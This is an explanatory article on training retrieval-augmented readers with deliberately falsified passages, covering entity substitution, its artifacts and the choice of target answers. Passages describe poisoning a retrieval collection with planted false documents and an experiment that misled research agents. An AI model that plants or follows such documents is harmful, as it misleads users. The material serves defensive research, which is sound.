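# Training retrieval-augmented readers on synthetic false passages

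## Why train a reader on false passages?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents found by a search system as well as what it learned in training. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a Facebook research team that introduced it in 2020 to reduce invented answers and keep answers current. However, the documents may be wrong, and the model tends to repeat their errors. One defense is to train the model on documents that researchers have deliberately falsified, in the hope that it learns when to distrust a document.

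A RAG system has two main components, a retriever that searches for documents and a reader that writes the answer. In the standard design, which Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, an encoder turns the question and every document into vectors, a similarity function scores each document against the question, and the retriever returns the few documents with the highest scores. The score does not measure whether a document is true. The reader, which security researchers often call the generator, is a language model that receives the question and the retrieved passages. It can also draw on what it learned in training, which is called its memory or parametric knowledge.

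An example helps to fix the other terms. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used the question of who produced the film *The Cardinal*. The correct answer is Otto Preminger. Suppose that the retriever returns three passages, paraphrased here:

- The Preminger passage describes Otto Preminger as a successful producer and lists *The Cardinal*, a 1963 film that he also directed, among his best-known work.
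- The novel passage concerns the 1950 bestseller *The Cardinal* by Henry Morton Robinson.
- The Ransohoff passage names Martin Ransohoff as the film's producer and adds that he co-founded Filmways, the company behind *The Addams Family*.

The Preminger passage is a gold passage, because it supports the correct answer. The novel passage is an irrelevant passage, because it supports no answer to the question, although its subject is close. The Ransohoff passage is a false passage, because it supports a wrong answer; how a passage came about doesn't matter to this label. Ransohoff did co-found Filmways, and only the link to *The Cardinal* is wrong. ChatGPT wrote the passage as background to its own answer when Xie and colleagues asked it the question without any documents, and nobody had asked it to write anything false.

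### How ordinary training produces credulity

A training example for a reader consists of a question, some passages and a target answer, which is the answer that training rewards. In ordinary training data the passages are either relevant and true or irrelevant, a split that Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) call a naive dichotomy in *Why So Gullible?*. Given the Preminger passage and the novel passage, the reader earns its reward by finding the passage that answers the question and repeating that answer. It doesn't need to check whether the passage is true, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because none of the answer-bearing passages are false. If a share *f* of them were false, the same rule would succeed only 1 − *f* of the time, and the reader would gain something by telling true from false.

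Experimental evidence suggests that how much a reader trusts retrieved passages depends on the passages it was trained on. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model T5 on passages from different ranks of the retriever's results. They then tested each version on entity substitutions, which are true passages in which another name, date or number replaces the correct answer. In one, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. The less often the training passages had contained the answer, the more often the reader ignored the altered passage and gave the answer it had memorized. Training on gold passages made this less frequent. That seemed like good news in 2021, when the worry was that readers relied too much on memorized answers and failed to pick up new facts.

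More recent evidence concerns contexts that lack the answer, rather than contexts that give a false one. In *TriageRAG*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on questions it had generated from a specialist corpus. When nearly every training context contained the answer, the reader scored 61.9% on a computer-science test with retrieved passages, below the 68.0% that the original model scored without passages. When about a fifth of the training contexts lacked the answer, the reader scored 68.2%. Varshney and Yadav conclude that a reader that never sees an unhelpful context in training learns to trust retrieved passages too much.

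Recent systems still readily accept outright falsehoods. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) placed false documents where research agents would retrieve them. These agents run many searches and then write a long report. One false document raised the average share of reports endorsing its conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models, including the three behind the open-source agents, had each classified it as misleading when told to check it with a search engine. So the open-source agents were adopting claims that their own models could refute when asked to. Instructing the agents to verify claims lowered the rate but not to zero, which leaves room for training to do better.

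### Where false passages come from

Some false passages are plain errors, which Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, attribute to inaccuracies in the retriever's database. Others were once true but are now out of date. Hong and colleagues also list fabricated text, and worry in particular about the growing volume of machine-written documents on the web. The Ransohoff passage would be a typical example of such a document.

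An attacker can also deliberately poison the collection that the retriever searches by planting documents in it. Mu and colleagues say that, for this to succeed, the planted text must be similar enough to the question to reach the top of the search results and misleading enough to override the reader's memory. Attackers can write text to meet both conditions. Tran and colleagues describe attacks that build natural-looking documents with self-contained chains of evidence and signals of authority.

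Readers often encounter false passages even without an attacker. Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LODESTAR*, took about 5,000 questions from five standard test sets, retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each, and had two language models judge which passages were misleading. Both models agreed that a passage was misleading in 20.3% to 35.0% of cases, depending on the retrieval system, and stronger retrieval tended to raise the share. Wikipedia is surely not wrong that often, so many of these passages are presumably accurate about something else, such as a remake or a namesake, and support a wrong answer only to the question asked. They still count as false passages, because a reader that repeats them will answer that question incorrectly.

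### Three cues to a false passage

The reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether a passage is misleading. In the same experiments by Hsu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was on average slightly more certain of its answer after a misleading passage than after other passages. Some systems could supply a trust score with each passage, but a reader without these scores has only the question, the passages and its memory, which leaves three cues.

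A reader can reject some false passages because they conflict with its memory. For example, a reader that remembers Germany as the enemy in 1917 can reject the passage about Taiwan. But people add retrieval to a model precisely where its memory is weak. When Xie and colleagues tested models on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT answered 44.6% correctly from memory and 44.4% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. Newer models know more, but obscure facts and recent events will always be a problem. Memory can also lead a reader to reject a true passage. For *The Cardinal*, ChatGPT wrongly remembered Ransohoff, so the gold passage conflicts with its memory, and a habit of rejecting such passages would protect the error. Likewise, an accurate report that a minister has resigned conflicts with an old memory just as a lie about the minister would.

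**Conflict between passages.** A reader given both the Preminger and Ransohoff passages can infer that something is wrong, even with no memory of the film, but it can't tell from the conflict alone which passage is wrong. One way to decide is to count how many passages support each answer. Xie and colleagues found that models lean towards the majority. On PopQA, ChatGPT chose its remembered answer over the rival 30.0% of the time when one passage in three supported it, and 86.2% of the time when two in three did. Counting works against isolated errors but fails when websites copy one another or an attacker plants several documents. It also needs at least two relevant passages, which a retriever may not find.

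Untrained readers seem to make poor use of conflicts between passages. When Hong and colleagues applied entity substitution to 35% of the retrieved passages, GPT-3.5's exact match (the share of answers identical to the reference answer after simple normalization) fell from 53.2% to 24.2%. That is below the 36.8% it reached with no passages. Performance fell even when gold passages were still in the context, so at least some of the conflicts were there to find.

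Cues in the text itself are of two very different kinds, and the difference between them causes much of the difficulty in designing training data.

Some signs also occur in real falsehoods, such as a page that contradicts itself or gives an impossible date. Style can be another sign when the writer is human. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster et al., 2019) cites a long line of work in which classifiers detect deception from changes in how people write. When the paper tested this approach on machine-written text, style helped identify who had written a sentence but was a poor guide to whether it was true. The classifier could spot a single machine-written sentence in a human article with high accuracy. But when a language model wrote both the true and the false sentences, the classifier separated them only 71% of the time, and when the falsehood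 consisted of two altered negations in a news article, it managed 53%, little better than chance. Language models now write far better than those tested in 2019, which is unlikely to make the task easier.

Other signs are artifacts, which are accidental traces of the method that produced a synthetic passage. Hong and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the founder of Victoria's Secret, Roy Raymond, and his wife, Gaye Raymond. Entity substitution changes the founder's name to Patrick Denham but leaves his wife as Gaye Raymond. They found such mismatches in 27.5% of substituted passages and in none of the passages that GPT-4 had rewritten, though they concede that machine-written passages may have artifacts of their own. A web page that named the wrong founder would seldom contain this kind of mismatch, because its author would have believed the wrong name throughout.

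Artifacts in a false passage can change a reader's behavior even without training. Xie and colleagues replaced Washington D.C. with London in a sentence about the American capital that also mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. When they had a model write a coherent false passage from scratch, readers generally accepted it. Xie and colleagues suggest that readers in earlier experiments rejected false passages partly because the text was incoherent. If so, those experiments underestimated how often readers accept coherent false passages.

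### The cue decides what a reader can learn

A training example might pair the Ransohoff passage and the novel passage with the target answer "Otto Preminger". (Whether the true answer is the right target is a separate choice.) If the reader has no memory of the film, there is no conflict with memory, no rival passage, and nothing odd in the text. Training can then reduce the error on this example only by storing the fact that Preminger produced *The Cardinal*. Storing that fact does not help with the next question and may even do harm. Varshney and Yadav cite two earlier studies, by Gekhman and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues, in which fine-tuning a model on facts it did not know encouraged it to make things up.

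Let *z* be everything the reader can observe about an answer-bearing passage, including any conflict with its memory or with other passages. On a new question, its best estimate of the probability that the passage is true is P(true | *z*). If *z* is unrelated to truth, this probability is 1 − *f* for every passage, gold or false. Apart from the facts it memorizes, the reader can then learn only to discount all passages equally, which doesn't help it tell true passages from false ones.

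Varshney and Yadav also trained a reader to give answers that its context did not contain, and the reader improved. This does not seem to be a counterexample, because their contexts lacked the evidence. A reader can often detect that a passage does not answer the question, but that signal is missing when a well-made false passage supplies an answer.

An artifact creates the opposite problem. If every false passage in the training set has a mismatched surname and no true passage does, the reader can get a perfect score just by checking surnames. Comparing passages or consulting memory wouldn't raise its score, so training wouldn't favor either. That reader would probably accept the whole Ransohoff passage as true, because it has no mismatched surname.

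The closest direct test of this worry used classifiers, not readers. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained misinformation detectors on data in which an incidental feature, such as a negative tone, accompanied falsehood, then reversed the pairing in the test data. They built two of their datasets by distorting the correct answers in question-answering collections, which makes those two especially relevant here. On the Natural Questions dataset, reversing the tone cut a DeBERTa classifier's accuracy from 90.0% to 30.0%. On the StreamingQA dataset, reversing the writing style cut it from 97.8% to 14.1%. Both reversed scores are far below chance, so the classifier had relied on the feature over the facts. The worst result, 0% for style on the Natural Questions dataset, deserves less weight because the comparison classifier scored only 46.7% there.

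Wan and colleagues also tested language models that they had prompted, but not trained, to detect misinformation. When they rewrote text to give it a formal or informal tone, the average accuracy of Llama 3 fell from 58.8% to 56.4%, while that of a trained DeBERTa classifier fell from 80.2% to 6.7%. Training had made the classifier more accurate before the rewriting, but it had also made it rely on whatever separated the two classes. A large reader has more knowledge to fall back on than a small classifier and may not fail so badly, but training would still reward it for relying on such differences.

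The same false passage can therefore be a good training example for one reader and useless for another, depending on what each remembers and which other passages appear with it. This leaves two questions about the method. The first is how researchers build false passages, and the contexts around them, that teach a reader something useful. The second is how well behavior learned on one kind of false passage transfers to another, and in particular whether a reader trained on synthetic false passages also resists false passages that weren't created to train it.

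## How does swapping a name or number make a true passage false?

Entity substitution makes a true passage false by replacing the answer in it with a different name or number. It was the most popular way to test readers on passages that contradict their memory when Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense surveyed the research in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024). Several later groups, including Hong and colleagues, built on the version that Longpre and colleagues published with reusable code in 2021.

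### The procedure

The procedure starts from a question *q*, its answer *a* and a passage *c* that contains the answer. It maps (*q*, *a*, *c*) to (*q*, *a′*, *c′*), where *a′* is a replacement answer and *c′* is the same passage with *a′* in place of *a*. There are four steps:

1. Run a named-entity recognizer, a program that finds names, dates and numbers in text and labels each with a type. Keep the question only if its answer is a person, date, number, organization or location.
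2. Link the answer to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, which lists its other names.
3. Draw a replacement, usually of the same type.
4. Replace every mention of the answer in the passage.

The answer to the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" is Germany, and the passage begins "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917". Germany is a location, so the program draws another location, Taiwan, to replace it. In the new passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan. The question and the rest of the passage stay the same, including the date and the remark that the war had started over two years earlier.

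The swap produces a false passage, in the sense used here, only if three conditions hold, and the program checks none of them. First, the original passage must support the answer, not just mention it. If Germany came up only in passing, the swap just puts an odd name in an irrelevant passage. Second, the replacement must be a wrong answer. Third, no other wording of the true answer can remain, or the passage will support both answers.

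Longpre and colleagues made *a′* the correct answer to the new example because they wanted readers to follow their passages. Someone who wants to train a skeptical reader can use the same passage but keep *a* as the target answer.

### Four ways to choose the replacement

The third step can follow different policies. Longpre and colleagues illustrated theirs with a question about who you meet at the gates of heaven and a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates. They had people rate 80 to 100 examples of each kind.

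| Policy | Source of the replacement | Who guards the gates | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | None | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Corpus substitution | Answers of the same type in the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type-swap substitution | Answers of a different type in the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not rated |
| Popularity substitution | Wikidata entities of the same type, within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
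| Alias substitution | Other names for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |

Corpus substitution, the standard policy, tests whether a reader answers from the passage or from memory when the new answer is like those it saw in training. The T5 readers of 2021 rarely gave the new answer more than half the time.

Popularity substitution tests whether the fame of the replacement name affects how often readers accept it. On questions close to the training data, they accepted famous names more often than obscure ones.

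Type-swap substitution replaces the answer in a passage with one of a different type, making the passage nonsensical to test for something like common sense. When a name replaced a date or number in questions close to the training data, T5 chose the original answer over the replacement at least 83% of the time.

Alias substitution replaces a name with another name for the same entity, so the passage stays true and serves as a control. Readers still gave an answer that was neither the old name nor the new one at least 15% of the time. Some of their difficulty with substituted passages therefore comes from the changed wording rather than falsehood.

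The two ratings are narrower than their names suggest. "Fluent" means that the replacement fits the sentence grammatically. "Correct" means that a rater who read the question and the altered passage marked the replacement as the answer. In 18% of corpus substitutions the rater marked something else, so those passages may not support the wrong answer clearly enough to count as false. The figure for unaltered text was 9%, so perhaps half of the 18% is ordinary disagreement. Neither rating covers plausibility, so the sentence about Taiwan would pass both.

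With so few examples, gaps of a few points mean little, but the 14-point gap in fluency between corpus and popularity substitution is probably real. Longpre and colleagues ran their popularity experiment only on people, which may explain the gap if the rated examples came from that experiment. One person's name can replace another's without making a sentence awkward, but swapping a number is more likely to produce nonsense, such as the "1000 sq metres farmers" in the United States in one of their altered passages.

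### A current dataset

The method has changed little since 2021. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) applied it to 174,640 questions from two standard collections, SQuAD and TriviaQA, to build *Faithfulness-QA*, a dataset released in April. They first ran an entity recognizer over the 19,035 Wikipedia paragraphs in SQuAD and stored every distinct result in a bank of 76,953 entities of eight types.

For each question, their program looks for an entity in the passage that matches the answer. It tries three rules in order:

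- The entity and the answer are identical, ignoring capitals.
- One contains the other, with an overlap of at least three characters.
- The entity overlaps at least half of the characters where the answer stands in the passage.

The program then draws an entity of the same type from the bank. It tries up to five times to find one between 0.3 and 3 times as long as the original, then replaces every mention of the original with it. In a passage about Lourdes, the Virgin Mary appears to Kiyomori, the name of a twelfth-century Japanese warlord, instead of Saint Bernadette Soubirous. Kiyomori has 8 characters and the original name has 26, so the replacement just meets the minimum length.

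Each new passage must then pass six filters. It must contain the replacement, differ from the old passage and have at least 50 characters. The replacement must have at least two characters and must not already occur in the old passage, and the original entity must not occur more than ten times. In the end, 99,094 passages remained, covering 56.7% of the questions. The largest group of dropped questions, 48,412, had answers that matched no entity.

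Ju and colleagues then audited 200 passages from the SQuAD half, and all 200 passed. This deserves little weight because the filters had already guaranteed that the replacement was present and that the text had changed, and replacing every mention nearly guarantees that the original entity is gone. The only other check was that the length was still reasonable. As Ju and colleagues acknowledge, they didn't check whether the passages make sense. They also left training a reader on the data to future work, so its value for training is unknown.

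One of the paper's examples looks like a failure. The question asks which island group uses the rufiyaa, and Sri Lanka is supposed to replace the Maldives, but the printed altered passage still mentions the Maldives. This may be a misprint, but the matching rules do allow such failures. If the answer "Maldives" matched a longer entity such as "Republic of Maldives", the program would replace only the longer name, and no filter checks whether "Maldives" still appears elsewhere, which would leave the passage supporting two answers.

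Faithfulness-QA is meant to train readers to follow their passages, so its target answer is the replacement. But each record also keeps the original passage and answer, so someone could use the same data to train readers to be skeptical of their passages.

### Editing facts about people who do not exist

Entity substitution usually makes a passage contradict what the reader learned in training. If the reader doesn't give the passage's answer, it may have detected a problem with the passage or used the answer it learned in training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) ruled out the second explanation by editing facts about fictional entities.

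The researchers started with 373 invented people, places, organizations and other things from the NeoQA dataset. Each has a list of attributes, such as a birth date or a headquarters. The researchers changed one attribute at a time, making four alternatives for each attribute. They shifted amounts by up to 20% and exact dates by up to a year, and picked values such as eye color from lists. For attributes with open-ended possibilities, such as professions, a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, proposed the alternatives. One of the three researchers then checked every alternative by hand and removed the highly implausible ones, such as a child who was not single. They did not change gender or spouse, because those are tied to too many other attributes.

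This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. In one pair, both records describe Sarah Kim, a small business owner, and agree on everything except her birth date, which is October 15, 1986 in one and August 14, 1987 in the other. The records are plain tables, so writing style doesn't help distinguish them either.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert showed such pairs to 13 models without naming any sources. The models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, which is close to chance, as one would expect when nothing the reader can observe is related to the truth. There isn't really a truth to find either, since Sarah Kim has no real birthday and one record is false only because the researcher decided it was.

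An edited fictional record can't teach a reader to spot falsehood until the researcher adds a cue, but the researcher then knows exactly which cue the reader is learning from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert added invented sources to study which ones models favor. Most models favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. A trainer could instead make one kind of source reliable and test whether the reader learns to use it. Because the records are fictional, the trainer wouldn't have to worry that the reader had already memorized the answers.

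### Which defects become artifacts

Substituted passages have several known defects, but not all are artifacts. A defect is an artifact only if it occurs more often with false passages than with true ones.

A swap most clearly makes a passage false when the new answer doesn't fit the surrounding text. This happens often, because the swap changes the answer and leaves the rest alone. In Faithfulness-QA, replacing Chicago with Amritsar meant that the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and the Chicago White Sox became the Amritsar White Sox. The program also leaves pronouns and abbreviations unchanged, so a woman's name may be followed by "he". Longpre and colleagues give an example in which the Jordan River became the "His Airness River", after a nickname of the basketball player Michael Jordan. The software had evidently mistaken the country Jordan for the player, and replacing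 every mention of the name also renamed the river.

Visible mismatches alone probably can't explain a large gain from training. Suppose that half of the answer-bearing passages in training are false, that 27.5% of the false ones contain a visible mismatch (the rate Hong and colleagues found), and that the reader learns to reject only those. About 42% of the passages it still accepts will be false (0.3625 out of 0.8625), a small improvement on 50%.

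A trained model can learn to detect a subtle mismatch that a person may overlook. The sentence about Taiwan, for example, doesn't contradict itself, but Taiwan rarely appears next to April 1917. A reader that rejects "Amritsar, Illinois" is using knowledge of geography. That knowledge will help it catch the occasional careless forgery, but real-world false passages tend to name a more plausible wrong answer.

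Recent models are still more likely to give a false answer after reading a coherent false passage than after reading a sentence with a crude swap. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with a bare substituted sentence, such as one making London the capital of Poland, and with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same kind of claim. The false answer was more probable with the passage than with the bare sentence on every model, by a median of 0.19. The passage was also longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate coherence. But padding the bare sentence with unrelated prose had an inconsistent effect outside one older family of models, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation.

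Researchers can repair the mismatches, but this takes extra work. Shaier and colleagues masked the answer and had a small language model, DistilBERT, fill the gap with words that suited the sentence. This helps with grammar, but the model doesn't revise the rest of the passage. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced all the entities in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with fictitious ones to test how far familiarity helps models reason. It used rules to keep each text consistent. For example, if fourteen casualties consist of nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must still add up. Dates must stay in order, and a place name must match the word for its inhabitants. For each document, an AI agent drafted the rules and twelve questions, and people corrected them, 15 people in all. This took about two hours per document, and each document yielded ten variants, so the work came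 to about twelve minutes per passage, which is still far longer than a plain swap takes.

A swap can leave a passage true while the training data label it false. Hong and colleagues give the example of replacing Samuel Clemens with Mark Twain, his pen name, though they expect such cases to be rare. A similar problem arises when a question has two right answers, so Fouilhé and colleagues excluded replacement capitals that were also correct for the country in question. These are labeling errors rather than artifacts, because they give the reader no way to recognize false passages, but they mean that training penalizes it for accepting some true ones.

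If replacements come from a different pool than true answers, a reader can identify an altered passage from the name alone. Hong and colleagues drew replacements of the same type partly to avoid such shortcuts, and corpus substitution goes further by drawing them from the dataset's own answers. Faithfulness-QA is more prone to the problem because its bank contains every distinct entity in the SQuAD paragraphs, including those that aren't the answer to any question, and the same bank supplies the replacements for TriviaQA. Kiyomori, for example, is presumably a rare answer to a trivia question. A reader trained on the original and altered passages together might learn to distrust obscure names, which would make it less reliable for looking up obscure facts.

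Entity substitution only works when the answer is an entity, so it can't alter an answer such as "because the ice melts". In Hong and colleagues' data, it left unaltered 27,916 of the 79,168 Natural Questions training items, about 35%, and just over half of the TriviaQA development questions. If these items stay in the training set, as they did for Natural Questions, the reader can learn to use question type as a shortcut, because passages that answer "why" are nearly always true, while those that answer "who" or "when" may be false. Dropping the items removes that shortcut but leaves the reader with no practice on such questions.

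*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a variant that does not require an entity answer. A model is asked to write about 50 words on a subject, and any entity in the text is replaced with another of the same type from the same field. The false detail can therefore appear anywhere in the passage, but it is still a swapped entity.

Entity substitution produces only one kind of falsehood. It never denies a true claim, invents an argument for a wrong one, or leaves out a crucial qualification. The reader can't exploit this gap in coverage to score better in training, but the gap matters later, when the reader encounters a kind of falsehood that wasn't in its training data. Rewriting whole passages with a language model covers more kinds.

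### Why researchers still use it

The obvious reason to make false passages by swapping names or numbers is that it is fast and needs little hardware. Ju and colleagues built their dataset in about five and a half hours on one machine without a graphics processor, or roughly five finished passages a second.

The method also gives researchers unusual control over how the true and false passages differ. A substituted passage has nearly the same length as the original and the same tone and style, the features that misled Wan and colleagues' classifiers. Anything a reader learns from the pair must therefore involve the answer and how it fits with the rest of the passage, the question or the reader's memory. Researchers can also vary one property of the answer, such as its fame, and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

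A researcher who swaps a name or number knows both the true answer and the planted one in advance, so a program can score the reader's answer by exact match. Passages written from scratch need more checking. When Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write passages, they used a second model to confirm that each one supported its intended answer, and discarded those that did not.

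## Which answer should the reader learn to give when a passage is false?

The same false passage can train a reader to do opposite things, depending on the target answer paired with it. Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, use the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The correct answer is Ukraine. Entity substitution replaces Ukraine with Brazil in the passage, so that Brazil borders Belarus, Romania and five other countries.

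If the target is Brazil, the answer in the false passage, the reader can produce it by copying. Its memory of Ukraine conflicts with that target, so training makes it rely less on memory. If the target is Ukraine, the reader has to use its memory or clues in the text instead of copying, so it learns to rely less on the passage. Researchers have also tried targets that favor neither source.

| Target | Rewarded answer | What the reader practices |
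|---|---|---|
| Substituted answer | Brazil | Following the passage |
| Original answer | Ukraine | Resisting the passage |
| Two answers | Brazil from the passage, Ukraine from memory | Keeping the two sources apart |
| Abstention | No single answer | Declining to choose when sources conflict |

### Following the passage

Longpre and colleagues taught the reader to give the substituted answer. They trained one T5 reader on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, with one retrieved passage per question. They trained a second reader on the same data plus an altered copy of every passage that contained the answer, which made the training set 25% larger.

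They measured the effect with the memorization ratio, which uses only questions that the reader answers correctly with the original passage. Let *o* be the share of these questions on which the reader still gives the original answer after the substitution, and *s* the share on which it gives the substituted one. The ratio is *o* / (*o* + *s*). It excludes all other answers, so a reader that nearly always gave a third answer could still have a ratio of zero.

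| Test questions | Memorization ratio | Exact match on unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, used in training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| Natural Questions, new, answer occurs in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| Natural Questions, new, answer absent from training | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA (questions about news articles) | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

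The reader became better at answering new questions from true passages, especially when it could not have memorized the answer. It became worse on its training questions, presumably because it relied less on the answers it had memorized.

The same table shows that when the reader gave either the original or the substituted answer on NewsQA, it gave the substituted one 99.4% of the time after training, up from 90.7%. This is an improvement if the altered passage contains updated information, but if the passage is deliberately false, training has made the reader more likely to repeat the falsehood.

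Ju and colleagues have yet to train a reader on Faithfulness-QA, so it offers no results to set beside these.

To keep readers from following irrelevant passages, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, trained them to prefer relevant passages to memory, and memory to irrelevant passages. They count a passage as relevant if it entails an answer to the question. When the passage is irrelevant, the target is the answer the model gave without any passage before this training, even if that answer is wrong. They found that training readers to give the correct answer alongside an irrelevant passage made them more likely to ignore relevant ones. Since the correct answer can't come from an irrelevant passage, the reader learns that passages don't matter.

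In one test by Li and colleagues, an altered passage put Roger Waters and David Gilmour in the Rolling Stones. Other models still answered Pink Floyd, while the trained reader answered "The Rolling Stones (from context)". They count a passage as relevant if it entails an answer, so their ranking places even a false passage above the model's memory. As future work, they mention a longer ranking with some sources above memory and others below it. That would solve the problem if the reader could be told where each source ranks.

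In *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained the reader by scoring its own answers instead of giving it answers to imitate. A response earned a reward if it contained the substituted answer and not the original one, and a penalty otherwise. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the share of responses containing the substituted answer rose from 46.0% to 94.9%, slightly above the 92.4% from ordinary fine-tuning. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 21.7% to 17.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 14.1%.

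The learned tendency to follow a false passage didn't always carry over to other false passages. Zhang and colleagues also tested their readers on coherent passages that GPT-4 had written to contradict a model's memory. On the part built from StrategyQA, whose questions require multi-step reasoning, two of the three models followed the passage more often after training, but Llama-2-7b-chat's rate fell from 73.5% to 64.9%.

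Their scoring rule applies the same penalty for mentioning the original answer whether or not the response also mentions the substituted one. A reader that answered "the passage names Brazil, but the country is Ukraine" would be penalized as much as one that ignored the passage. GPT-4, which they tested without training, tended to give both answers. Many people would want a reader to do that, but this rule would train it not to. Zhang and colleagues call a model trustworthy if it answers from the passage and not from memory, which is nearly the opposite of what someone worried about false passages would mean by the word.

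### Resisting the passage

The original answer is the natural training target if false passages are expected. But when the reader is given a single well-made passage, its only useful cue is whether the passage conflicts with its memory, and such a conflict may mean something different in training than in use.

Suppose a trainer alters passages only for questions the reader can already answer, and adds true passages that agree with the reader's memory. Every passage that conflicts with memory is then false, so the reader can get a perfect score by rejecting whatever contradicts its memory. After training, it would also reject true passages that correct its errors, such as ChatGPT's mistaken memory that Ransohoff produced *The Cardinal*.

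A small calculation shows when siding with memory pays. Let *m* be the probability that the reader's memory of an answer is right, and *f* the share of answer-bearing passages that are false, and assume that the two kinds of error are independent. Memory is right and the passage false with probability *mf*. The passage is true and memory wrong with probability (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*). If both are wrong, it doesn't matter which one the reader picks. Memory is therefore the better bet when

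*mf* > (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*), which simplifies to *m* > 1 − *f*.

In words, the reader should side with its memory only if its memory is more reliable than the passages.

*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) provides figures for *m*. Without any passage, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 89% of the paper's questions from TriviaQA, 66% from Natural Questions and 17% from NewsQA. Siding with memory would therefore be the better choice once more than 11% of the passages were false on TriviaQA, 34% on Natural Questions and 83% on NewsQA. Current models know more than GPT-3.5, which lowers all three thresholds for facts settled before their training, but not for later events.

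The main purpose of their study was to see whether models accept true corrections. Earlier experiments had mostly contradicted a correct memory with a false passage. Kortukov and colleagues did the reverse, in three stages:

1. They asked each model questions from six datasets without a passage and recorded its answers.
2. They discarded the correct answers and those that were compatible with the dataset's own passage, for example because they were merely too broad. This left wrong memories that a real document contradicted.
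3. They asked the remaining questions again, with that document.

In one case, a model answered from memory that Nikola Tesla had contracted malaria in 1873, but the document reported cholera. On Natural Questions, such conflicts arose in 54% of questions for Llama2-7B and 39% for the larger Mixtral-8x7B.

The models seldom kept their wrong answers. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B did so in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. GPT-3.5 did so more often on TriviaQA, at 12.0%. On average, Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B switched to the correct answer about 77% of the time. Most of the remaining responses were counted as new errors, but when Kortukov and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand, they found that 65 weren't real errors, because the answer was in the wrong format, was also correct, or differed from a label that was itself wrong.

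Corrections failed more often when the document also mentioned the model's original wrong answer. One document reported that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, and the model still answered Beyoncé. For Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, mentioning the original answer raised the chance that the model kept it by 2 to 11 percentage points. Adding the wrong answer after the words "Unrelated text" had a similar effect, raising the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept on the SQuAD dataset from 0.4% to 12.0%.

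Real corrections often mention the answer they replace. An article about a new president, for example, usually names the previous one. Kortukov and colleagues took questions whose answers change over time and found the model's remembered answer on the source web page 23% to 33% of the time. If a reader were trained to prefer its remembered answer, a page that should correct that answer would often appear to confirm it.

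None of this directly measures how many true corrections a reader would stop accepting after skeptical training. Kortukov and colleagues used only true documents that contained the answer, and they didn't train any model to resist false ones. Their experiment shows how many corrections an ordinary reader accepts, which is the most that skeptical training could lose. It is plausible that training on original answers would make a reader accept fewer corrections, but this is still a prediction.

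The first two stages of their method also suggest a remedy. They produce true passages that contradict the reader's memory, and a skeptical training set tends to lack such passages. A trainer could mix these with false passages and make the true answer the target for both, so that conflict with memory would no longer mean a passage is false.

The reader would need another signal, and the best candidate is its confidence in what it remembers. The inequality above uses an average, but the reader could apply it to each question, rejecting a passage about the borders of Ukraine and accepting one about an obscure footballer. This requires the reader's confidence to match how reliable each memory is. It also leaves an attacker free to target facts that models remember poorly, where accepting the passage is right on average but would be wrong in that instance.

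### Giving both answers, or none

Training the reader to give two answers leaves the choice between them for later. Neeman and colleagues trained T5 to write one answer from the passage and one from memory. The memory target was always the original answer. The passage target was the original answer for a true passage, the substituted answer for an altered one, and "unanswerable" if the passage was missing or chosen at random. A system built on such a reader could report that the answer is Brazil according to the passage and Ukraine according to the model's memory, and let the user decide.

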